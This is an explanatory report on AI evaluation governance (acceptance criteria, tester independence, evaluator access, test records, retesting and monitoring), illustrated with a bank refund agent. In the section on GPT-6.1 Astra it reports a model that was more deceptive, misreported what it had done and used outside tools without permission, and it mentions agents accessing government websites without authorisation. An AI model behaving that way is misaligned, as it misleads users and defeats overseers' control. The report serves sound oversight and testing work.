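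When an AI takes over people's work, their performance is the obvious standard for judging it. If the bank's telephone staff skip the identity check in 1 of every 500 refund calls, an agent that skips it in 1 of 1,000 looks like an improvement. The EU code requires developers to report how their models' scores compare with human scores, where applicable. The result depends heavily on which people they choose, since trainees at the end of a night shift are easier to beat than experienced staff with time to think. The errors also differ in kind, because a fraudster who finds wording that fools the agent can reuse it in every conversation until the bank notices, whereas a caller who fools one clerk may fail with the next.

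Developers of the most capable models often set a capability level that triggers extra safeguards. They can test whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, but they can't wait for catastrophes to happen in order to calculate a failure rate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development.

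Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, but with stronger protections because the model had reached that threshold.

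A developer can judge its model to be below such a level by testing it half-heartedly, or by interpreting words like "many" and "well-protected" in its own favour. If the model is above the level, the developer usually also decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

### What 1 in 1,000 means at the bank

Suppose a manager proposes a limit of one unverified payment in 1,000 conversations. At 50,000 conversations a month, that allows 50 unverified payments. Each can cost up to $200, so the bank could lose at most $10,000 a month. If the fraud department thinks one in five would go to the wrong person, the likely loss is at most $2,000 a month, which a bank can afford.

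Being able to afford the losses isn't enough to justify the manager's limit. At their rate of 1 in 500, the telephone staff would make about ten unverified payments in the same 5,000 refund requests, so a limit of 50 would let the agent fail five times as often as they do. The $2,000 estimate also assumes that failures happen at random, so it leaves out the $100,000 that a fraudster with a reusable trick could take. It is hard to justify tolerating 50 failures a month when the bank's engineers could prevent nearly all of them with a few weeks of work, by making the payment service reject any instruction that lacks a verified identity.

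The bank decides to build the block. It also keeps a limit on the agent in case the block fails or somebody switches it off. The limit is five unverified payment instructions a month, half the staff's rate. Five a month is 1 in 1,000 refund conversations, or 1 in 10,000 of all conversations.

The bank must next decide how much margin to add. A run of 3,000 refund prompts without a failure would support this limit with 95% confidence, but that allows only for chance, not for differences between the prompts and what real customers ask. To allow for those differences, the bank could require evidence for half the rate, 1 in 2,000, which takes about 6,000 trials without a failure. It should base the margin on experience where possible. If its last three automated services failed one and a half times as often in use as in testing, a factor of two is reasonable, but 1.2 is too small.

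Margins also make good systems more likely to fail the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing the 3,000-trial test, and the longer test raises this to about 45%. Allowing one failure in about 9,500 trials supports the same claim of 1 in 2,000 and lowers the chance of wrongly rejecting this agent to about 25%, but it requires 3,500 more trials.

Suppose the bank can't afford that many. It could run 3,000 trials and take its margin in another form, by sending the agent only a fifth of refund requests for the first three months. Its written criteria might read:

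> The agent may launch only if it sends no payment instruction without an identity check in 3,000 simulated refund conversations, each with a different prompt, and refuses no more than 2% of valid refunds. Engineers must also have closed every route the red team used to obtain a payment. A good result on one criterion does not make up for a failure on another.

### One failure in 3,000

The agent makes one unverified payment in 3,000 trials, so it fails the test. The criterion required the bank to rule out a failure rate above the limit, and with one failure the 95% upper bound rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, or eight unverified payments a month at full volume. The project manager points out that 1 in 3,000 is a third of the limit. That is a fair estimate of the failure rate, but 3,000 trials with one failure are too few to rule out a rate above the limit.

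The bank should not simply run the test again. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing any one run of 3,000, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one run in ten. The bank also should not extend the test because of the failure, unless its plan already provided for that.

The bank should read the failed trial's transcript. Perhaps the identity service was slow and the agent treated a "pending" message as approval. Engineers can correct that, but the corrected agent is a new version, and the change may have affected conversations that went well before. The new version needs another 3,000 trials with fresh prompts, and the prompt that caused the failure goes into the permanent test set. If the fault is in the test software instead, the bank may discard the trial, provided it also checks the 2,999 successes for the same fault and discards any it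 affected.

If nobody can find the cause, the bank could launch the agent without access to the payment service, so that it explains refunds and staff approve them. That would be a different product with less risk, and the bank could judge it against criteria written for it. Launching the original agent "on an exceptional basis" would not reduce the risk.

### Who can stop a release

Someone must have the authority to act on a failed test. Samwald and colleagues presume that the following arrangement is adequate if it is appropriate to the risks. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks those activities create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work and must not also be responsible for research or products. A board committee oversees them, and internal audit, with outside help as appropriate, gives the board assurance that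 the process is adequate.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. That committee has the authority to delay a release, according to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). The advisory group probably knows the test results best, but it can't stop a launch by itself. One argument for leaving the decision to leaders is that they answer for the whole company, while specialists might never find a model safe enough, but leaders also lose the most from a delay.

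The bank could require the chief risk officer's signature before launch and allow only the board's risk committee to overrule a refusal, and only in writing. Keeping the agent switched off until someone signs matters because, if it could launch unless someone objected, it could launch without the risk officer's review while they were on holiday.

Developers may have to make the decision well before public release, because a model that can write code and use the internet may do harm while only employees have access to it. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that OpenAI runs before employees start using a model.

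### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release after internal tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

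The model "didn't quite meet the bar", Jain said in a statement quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). It had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour. The two may have been closely related, since an agent that tries harder to complete a refund may also try harder to get past a faulty identity check. If OpenAI had relied on one overall score, the improvement might have hidden the unauthorised behaviour.

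The decision is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI was able and willing to stop a release, at some commercial cost. It is weaker evidence about the criteria. Jain described a decline from the previous model, not a missed numerical threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had set the criteria before it saw the results. The tests also weren't the only pressure on the company. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) notes that OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the newspaper's report. Companies may have shelved other models without outsiders knowing, or released models that did no better.

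### Should developers choose their own criteria?

In a post that circulated with BBC's *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed OpenAI's decision but said that without mandatory safety and testing standards, "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". His complaint applies to nearly every document in this field, because the organisation being tested sets the values for its own acceptance criteria. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants legally binding safety standards like those in other high-impact industries, and calls this approach "easy and well-tested".

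The usual objection to common thresholds is that nobody knows enough to set them. The EU code acknowledges that the best methods for making these models safe are still evolving. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence about risk. But OpenAI doubts that such cases can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Aviation regulators can set a numerical target for catastrophic failures, but no one can say which test score corresponds to a one-in-a-million chance of losing control of a model.

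This reply is convincing for loss of control but much less so for the bank. A banking regulator knows roughly what an unverified payment costs and could set a common limit now. Even where the science is poor, that is an odd reason to let developers choose the number, since they don't know the safe value either and have a financial interest in a lenient one. The code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that the available data can't yet settle. The better argument against common values is that every developer would work towards the same test, so a flaw in it would affect them all.

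OpenAI wants shared standards, and its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at successive thresholds that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The company argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, which gives even a careful developer a reason to dislike choosing its own criteria. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it does not specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass. Until someone can specify these, a regulator could at least require each developer to submit its own limits before testing begins and then report its results against them.

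## Who does the testing, and how independent they must be

Testers are independent to the extent that people who gain from a good result can't influence what the testers look for, find or report. The bank's launch rule allows no unverified payments in 3,000 simulated conversations. Suppose an employee finds one in the logs on the last day of testing. If that employee built the agent, promised the launch date to a manager and will get a bonus for meeting it, they have several reasons to call the failure a glitch in the test software. They may be right, but nobody else at the bank has much reason to believe them.

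### From the engineers to the government

The engineers who built the agent are its cheapest testers, and they know which parts are fragile. But they test it with the same assumptions they used to build it. Even an honest engineer who never imagined that the identity service might fail to reply won't have handled an empty reply in the code, and won't write a test for one.

A separate internal team doesn't share all of the builders' assumptions and isn't defending its own work, but its effectiveness depends on who it reports to. If the builders and the testers both report to the head of product, that person can settle every disagreement in favour of launching on time.

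Internal auditors usually don't test the agent. They check whether the testers followed the plan, and they report to the board. If someone deleted one failed conversation from a set of 3,000, rereading a random 100 of the rest would not reveal the deletion, so the auditors should compare the number of conversations the software ran with the number in the results.

An outside evaluator may have seen similar agents fail at other banks, and has no career at this one to protect. A government body doesn't depend on the bank's money, and can demand documents if the law gives it that power. Many government testers don't have that power. For example, NIST's testing programme for submitted models is voluntary.

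| Who tests | What they are well placed to catch | What they tend to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers who built the system | Faults in parts they know to be fragile | Anything they assumed would not happen | A few days of their time |
| A separate internal team | The builders' mistaken assumptions | Problems the whole company overlooks or would rather not find | Permanent salaries |
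| Internal audit | Skipped tests, missing records, criteria that changed after the results | Weaknesses in a test that followed its plan | Staff who understand both auditing and AI |
| A hired outside evaluator | Failures familiar from other companies, and conclusions the evidence doesn't support | Whatever the company doesn't show them | Fees, employees' time and some risk of leaks |
| A government body | Gaps between what companies know and what they publish | Details of a single product, and recent changes to it | Public money and delay |

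A company that pays for expensive testing still needs the cheaper kinds. If it gives an outside evaluator an agent full of basic faults, the evaluator will spend two weeks finding what the company's own engineers could have found in an afternoon.

Developers now also use AI to review their own work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by the company's model Claude of the report's assessment of misalignment risk. Such a review may find contradictions quickly and cheaply, but a developer's model is not an independent judge of its other models or of itself.

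### What the documents demand

NIST's risk framework calls it best practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. Under its outcome MEASURE 1.3, regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both, so an expert from another department is enough. NIST also wants the organisation to consult domain experts, users and affected communities as its risk tolerance requires. At the bank, these could be the fraud department and some customers who don't own a mobile phone.

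The White House memorandum for federal agencies requires a similar degree of independence. The reviewer may work for the same agency but must not have worked on the system. The White House accord goes further. It calls for an outsider and gives the six companies until 31 December 2026 to hire one.

The EU code of practice, by Samwald and colleagues, has the most detailed rules. Appendix 3.5 requires developers to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It must also understand the risk, have experience evaluating models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission. Without this rule, a developer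 could train its next model on the test questions.

Two exemptions weaken the requirement. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the assessment. This avoids repeating a month of work after a small update, but the developer makes the comparison, so an internal judgement can remove the external check. The developer is also excused if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and a developer that offers them only five days and very little information can easily end up without one.

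### Skill, computing power and time

Appendix 3.4 of the code covers what evaluation teams need, whether or not they work for the developer, because even an independent tester is of little use without the skill and time to find problems. The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Samwald and colleagues suggest indicators of this expertise, such as a doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. For example, a team testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen needs a biologist who can tell whether the model's instructions would work and an engineer who can spot when the software has cut them off halfway. Evaluation teams also need enough computing power for long runs and reruns.

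The code's indicative minimum for testing time is 20 business days for most risks and methods. If the bank's test system can handle 300 conversations a day, an evaluator could run 6,000 in 20 days, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000, provided no failures occur. Ten days would allow 3,000 conversations, which is just enough for the bank's limit of 1 in 1,000 but would leave no time for reruns after a software fault. In five days, the evaluator could rule out only rates above about 1 in 500, which is how often the bank's telephone staff skip the check.

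Outside evaluators have often had less than 20 days to test a model. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. METR called its work a preliminary assessment. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

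### Three levels of access

The EU code does not specify how much access is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it, and time as separate kinds of access. They then propose three levels of access, which they believe correspond to the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They expect the standards may change.

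| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can conclude | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Can question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning; minimal information | The model can do whatever it did in the test, but its failures are weak evidence that it lacks an ability | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
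| AL2, grey-box | Can also see some of the model's internal workings; substantial information | How close the model came to answering differently, and whether the developer's own tests had blind spots | A model with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3, white-box | Can see all the internal workings and train the model further; comprehensive information | Whether refusals were hiding an ability, with the strongest available evidence if the ability seems to be absent | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

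Suppose a tester asks the bank's agent to skip the identity check, and its reply begins with "Sorry". With black-box access, the tester learns only that the agent refused this time. Grey-box access can include *log-probabilities*, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. These might show a 4% chance that the reply would have begun with "Sure". A black-box tester would need to send the same message about 74 times to have a 95% chance of seeing such a reply at least once.

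White-box access matters most when testing for dangerous abilities. A model may refuse every request for help with a cyberattack because it can't help, or because its developer trained it to refuse. Evaluators with white-box access can train the refusals away and ask again. If they make a serious attempt and the model still can't help, a criminal who stole it probably couldn't get help from it either. Evaluators who can't see the model's internal workings can sometimes get part of this benefit from a "helpful-only" version, which the developer supplies without the trained refusals.

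Only the developer can give testers white-box access to a model the bank licenses. But the bank can give them access to its own connecting software, payment logs and reviewers' queue, where the faults that cost it money may well be.

### METR's two reviews of Anthropic

In one recent case, evaluators saw a great deal of internal information but didn't test the models it described, so the case doesn't fit neatly into the three levels. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time workers. They held about 15 interviews and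 reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't be surprising. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, which by METR's main calculation has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

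Outsiders couldn't have done this analysis, because it used scores from models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with the public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to maintain.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a review of what Anthropic's August risk report had told the public about automated research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR had also read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According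 to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

So the public report understated the acceleration without contradicting Anthropic's own best estimate, and its readers had no way to notice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That disagreement matters because such a threshold is supposed to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

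The same work shows how little an outside reviewer may be able to share. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both publications. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its summary of redactions that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the loss worse, because other experts who might have interpreted the evidence differently can't see it.

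Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. It could decline individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

These terms were still better than earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of a different part of the August report. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. But where a company has a veto and the evaluator may not mention its use, the public can't know whether unfavourable reviews exist. For the assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary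 before METR signed off on it.

### Confidentiality, cost and a shortage of evaluators

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who can retrain a model and examine its safety filters will learn how to get round them. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them because the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

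Evaluators can also be hacked. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes no sensitive information got out, but counted both incidents as near misses. It already had six confidentiality levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name (METR, 2026).

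Charnock and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce these risks that other industries use, including expiring accounts, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not take them away. Confidentiality also doesn't justify keeping evidence from everyone. Under the EU code, developers must show the AI Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and EU law protects what they submit. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting METR's assessment at all, but wants the US Congress to obtain the full version. A government body that can demand the evidence and keep it secret seems the natural solution to redactions.

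The staff time required is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, and Anthropic employs thousands. The greater burden probably falls on the few employees who understand the data and have to explain it. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison, and standard terms so that each evaluation doesn't begin with weeks of negotiation.

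For a smaller organisation, cost can determine whether to hire outside testers. If an outside evaluation of the bank's agent costs $100,000, that equals 50 months of the $2,000 monthly loss the fraud department expected under the manager's first proposal, but it also equals what one fraudster could take with a reusable trick. The bank could reasonably have its own separate team run the 3,000 routine conversations and pay outsiders to spend a week trying to deceive the agent.

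Evaluators are in short supply. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) notes that METR has told journalists it has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models. Yet Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. During the assessment at Anthropic, METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job there and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

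The supply of independent evaluators can grow. METR's *Updates* lists funding commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. A legal requirement would speed up that growth by guaranteeing demand, though it might first attract firms that know more about audits than about AI. The current shortage doesn't justify having no requirement, but it is a reason to phase one in, starting with the most dangerous models.

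These drawbacks must be weighed against the conflict of interest in self-testing. A developer gains from a reassuring result, and its employees can lean towards one without lying. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's risk report from February 2026 gives a small example. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about whether a model could automate research and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about risk in any case, partly because so few people took part. It agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. The miscount and the August wording both leaned towards reassurance. Two examples are too few to establish a bias, but Anthropic has let outsiders see more than most companies have, so similar slips elsewhere may have gone unnoticed.

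### Who pays the evaluator

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepts access and free use of their models. Gyges doesn't think this makes METR independent, because free use of the models is worth money, some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND programme, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges's main objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges therefore rejects Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

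Gyges wrote this in September, and METR's November reviews are some evidence against the harsher part of it. An evaluator doing its friends a favour probably wouldn't have announced that the company's public report understated the acceleration, or complained about redactions. The point about Anthropic's power to end the arrangement still holds. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It could use its $71 million in new commitments to replace the free tokens, but it has no other way to see Anthropic's internal data. Control over access therefore gives a company much of the leverage over an evaluator like METR that paying a fee gives it over a commercial one.

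A fee doesn't automatically create the financial dependence that the EU code rules out. An evaluator can afford to lose the bank as a client if the bank provides 1% of its income, but not if it provides 60%. Even if every evaluator is honest, the bank can gain an advantage by choosing which evaluators to hire and which report to show. Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of approving the bank's agent because it is a borderline case. If the bank quietly hires three evaluators and shows the board only the best report, its chance of having an approval to show rises to about 66%.

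The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much the source of the money alone mattered. Deception in a model is also harder to measure than smoke, so an AI evaluator has more room for a generous judgement.

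No central fund exists for AI evaluations, but the bank can copy parts of the design. The board's risk committee, rather than the project manager, could choose the evaluator and agree a fixed fee, payable whatever the result. The contract could cover three years, so that the evaluator doesn't lose its next job over one unfavourable report. It could also require the bank to give its regulator every report it commissions.

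## Keeping records, monitoring after release and retesting

An auditor checking the bank's test of its refund agent needs to know exactly what the testers did. The bank's own team will need the same information if a new version scores worse six months later and nobody remembers whether the test has changed. After release, the bank also has to notice when the agent stops behaving as it did in the test.

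### What a test record must contain

Under outcome MEASURE 2.1 of NIST's risk framework, an organisation documents its test sets, its metrics and the tools it used. Part 3 of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the software-testing series, is more detailed, with templates for documents including the test plan, execution log, incident reports and completion report.

Records of AI tests need some further entries. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends numbering versions of the test as well as of the model. A change from version 1 to version 2 would indicate a significant redesign, while a change in the last digit would indicate a bug fix. Without such numbers, the bank might compare 97% on an old test with 94% on a harder one and conclude that its agent had got worse. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and discarded, because the best score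 from 20 attempts usually overstates the system's performance.

NIST thinks the methods section of an AI evaluation should be longer than in other fields and should explain the evaluators' choices. Readers should learn what the evaluators could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and how the results' relevance may change over time. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), adds conflicts of interest to the minimum that evaluators should disclose.

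The main record for developers who sign the EU code of practice is the Model Report they send to the AI Office. The code requires this report to describe how the developer built the model, what instructions the model receives before a user writes anything, and how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation. The report also includes any available reports from outside evaluators and outlines how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months. Developers must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

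The bank has no such form to fill in. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft, provide templates for models and datasets but leave out whole systems, because documentation practice there is less mature. The bank can ask its supplier for a completed model template, but has to design its own record for the agent. It might look like this:

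| Entry | What the bank wrote |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether the agent may launch |
| Criteria, fixed on 2 February | No payment instruction without an identity check in 3,000 refund conversations; no more than 2% of valid refunds refused |
| System | Agent 4.2: the supplier's model of 14 January, instruction file 31, the refund rules of 1 February, and test copies of the identity and payment services |
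| Settings | Temperature 0.3, medium reasoning effort, all safeguards on, the supplier's own servers |
| Data | 3,000 prompts, selected at random from last year's customer requests; the engineers had not seen them |
| Test code | Version 2.3.0 |
| Run | 9–20 March, one conversation per prompt |
| Results | No unverified payment instructions, so a rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The agent refused 31 of 2,400 valid refunds (1.3%, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 1.8%) |
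| Results for each item | A file with the prompt, transcript, log entries and verdict for every conversation |
| Departures from the plan | The test payment service failed on 12 March and interrupted 41 conversations. The team reran all 41 before reading any of them |
| Earlier runs | Version 4.1 failed in February, with one unverified payment instruction in 3,000. Engineers corrected the way it handled "pending" messages |
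| Not measured | Deliberate fraud (see the red team's report), failures of the identity service, languages other than English and Spanish |
| Testers | Two members of the separate test team, who report to the chief risk officer and get no launch bonus |
| Valid until | Any change that is not on the list of minor changes, a doubling of refund requests, a new identity supplier, or 20 September |

The entry about 12 March lets a reader rule out the possibility that the team read the 41 conversations first and reran only those that had gone badly. Selecting them that way would have made the result worth much less.

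The file of individual results is most useful for later comparisons. Suppose versions 4.2 and 4.3 each refuse 31 valid refunds, but 25 of version 4.3's refusals are for customers with two surnames, whom version 4.2 served correctly. Comparing only the totals would miss this new fault.

Someone who repeats the test from this record should expect similar rates, but not identical replies. A model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero, as the network notes, for example because of how the provider groups requests from different customers. Readers also need different amounts of detail. ISED suggests giving the public less than trusted bodies such as governments, and giving developers the detailed findings they need to fix weaknesses.

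### Why a result expires

In April, customers complain that the agent keeps asking them to identify themselves. An engineer adds a line to its instructions: "Don't ask customers to repeat steps they have already completed." The engineer doesn't record the change, because it is only one sentence and the code hasn't changed. The agent now accepts an identity check that the customer passed in a different conversation the previous week. The bank's record of 3,000 conversations describes the agent before this change, but the board still sees the March result.

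Requiring engineers to document their changes won't reliably prevent this, since the engineer didn't think of the sentence as a change. It would be safer to store the instructions with the code and have the launch software reject any combination of model, instructions and tools without a valid test record.

The model can also change without the bank changing it, because providers sometimes alter how they run a model, as the network warns. The bank could check for this by running the same 200 conversations every week. If a change introduced a fault that affected one conversation in 100, this check would have about an 87% chance of encountering it in the first week. For a fault that affects one in 1,000, the chance is only about 18%, so a weekly check can't replace the full test.

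Customers change too. Some learn which phrases get a quick refund, and fraudsters share them. The bank may introduce an account for teenagers, who write to the agent differently from last year's customers. The answer key can also go out of date. ISED gives the example of a test question asking who is prime minister of Canada. If the bank extends its refund deadline from 30 days to 60, an agent that gives the new deadline will fail the old test.

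### When to test again

The EU code has the most explicit timetable of the documents compared earlier, though it applies only to developers of the most capable models. The timetable combines frequent, light checks with occasional thorough ones.

Samwald and colleagues describe "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated benchmarks, which a developer runs at trigger points that it has defined and justified in its safety framework. These points can depend on time, the computing power used for training, the stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computing power the model can use to answer, or what it can do with its tools. For example, a developer might test a model every four weeks during training and again before letting employees use it. If the results are worrying, the developer tests more broadly or deeply, or begins a full assessment.

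A full assessment covers every step from listing the risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. The developer must complete one before putting the model on the market, and another if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for release no longer holds. Such grounds include new tools, further training, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, and research showing that an earlier test was misleading. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases, it must finish within a "reasonable amount of time".

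Measure 7.6 also requires a developer to send the AI Office an updated Model Report, based on a full assessment, at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The developer may reuse the parts of the previous assessment that are still appropriate. The deadline does not apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

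In the yearly review of its safety framework, the developer checks whether its procedures will still suit its models over the next 12 months and whether it has followed them since the last review. It must bring the review forward if it has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that the developer isn't following it.

The weak point in this arrangement is the lighter-touch evaluation, which doesn't have to meet the code's standards for rigour and capability elicitation. The developer also decides when to run it. If a quick benchmark fails to bring out a new ability, the developer may see no reason to begin the full assessment that would have found it. The six-month deadline reduces this risk, but a developer can avoid the deadline by concluding that nothing has changed, perhaps based on the same benchmark.

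The bank can use a simpler version of the timetable. Any change to the model, instructions, tools or refund rules requires the full test of 3,000 conversations with fresh prompts. Minor changes, such as a new colour for the chat window, require only the weekly check of 200 conversations. The full test takes ten working days, so engineers would need to release their edits together, perhaps every two months. The bank should write the list of minor changes before anyone needs it, much as makers of medical devices can get some changes approved in advance. It should also repeat the full test with recent customer requests every six months, even if it has changed nothing.

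### What to monitor

Under MEASURE 2.4, NIST expects organisations to monitor how a system and its components behave in use. MEASURE 3 covers tracking risks over time, including those that are unanticipated or hard to measure. It also calls for organisations to give users ways to report problems and appeal against outcomes, and to use this feedback in their evaluation metrics. AISI Japan, the country's AI Safety Institute, supports continued evaluation in use because contact with real users, data and tools shapes an AI system's behaviour, so nobody can fully establish that behaviour before release.

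NIST's main work on the subject in 2026 is a survey of what makes monitoring difficult. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted the material into six kinds of monitoring, which the bank could apply as follows:

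| Kind of monitoring | Question | Signal at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Payment instructions without an identity check; valid refunds refused |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | How often the identity service is slow or fails to reply |
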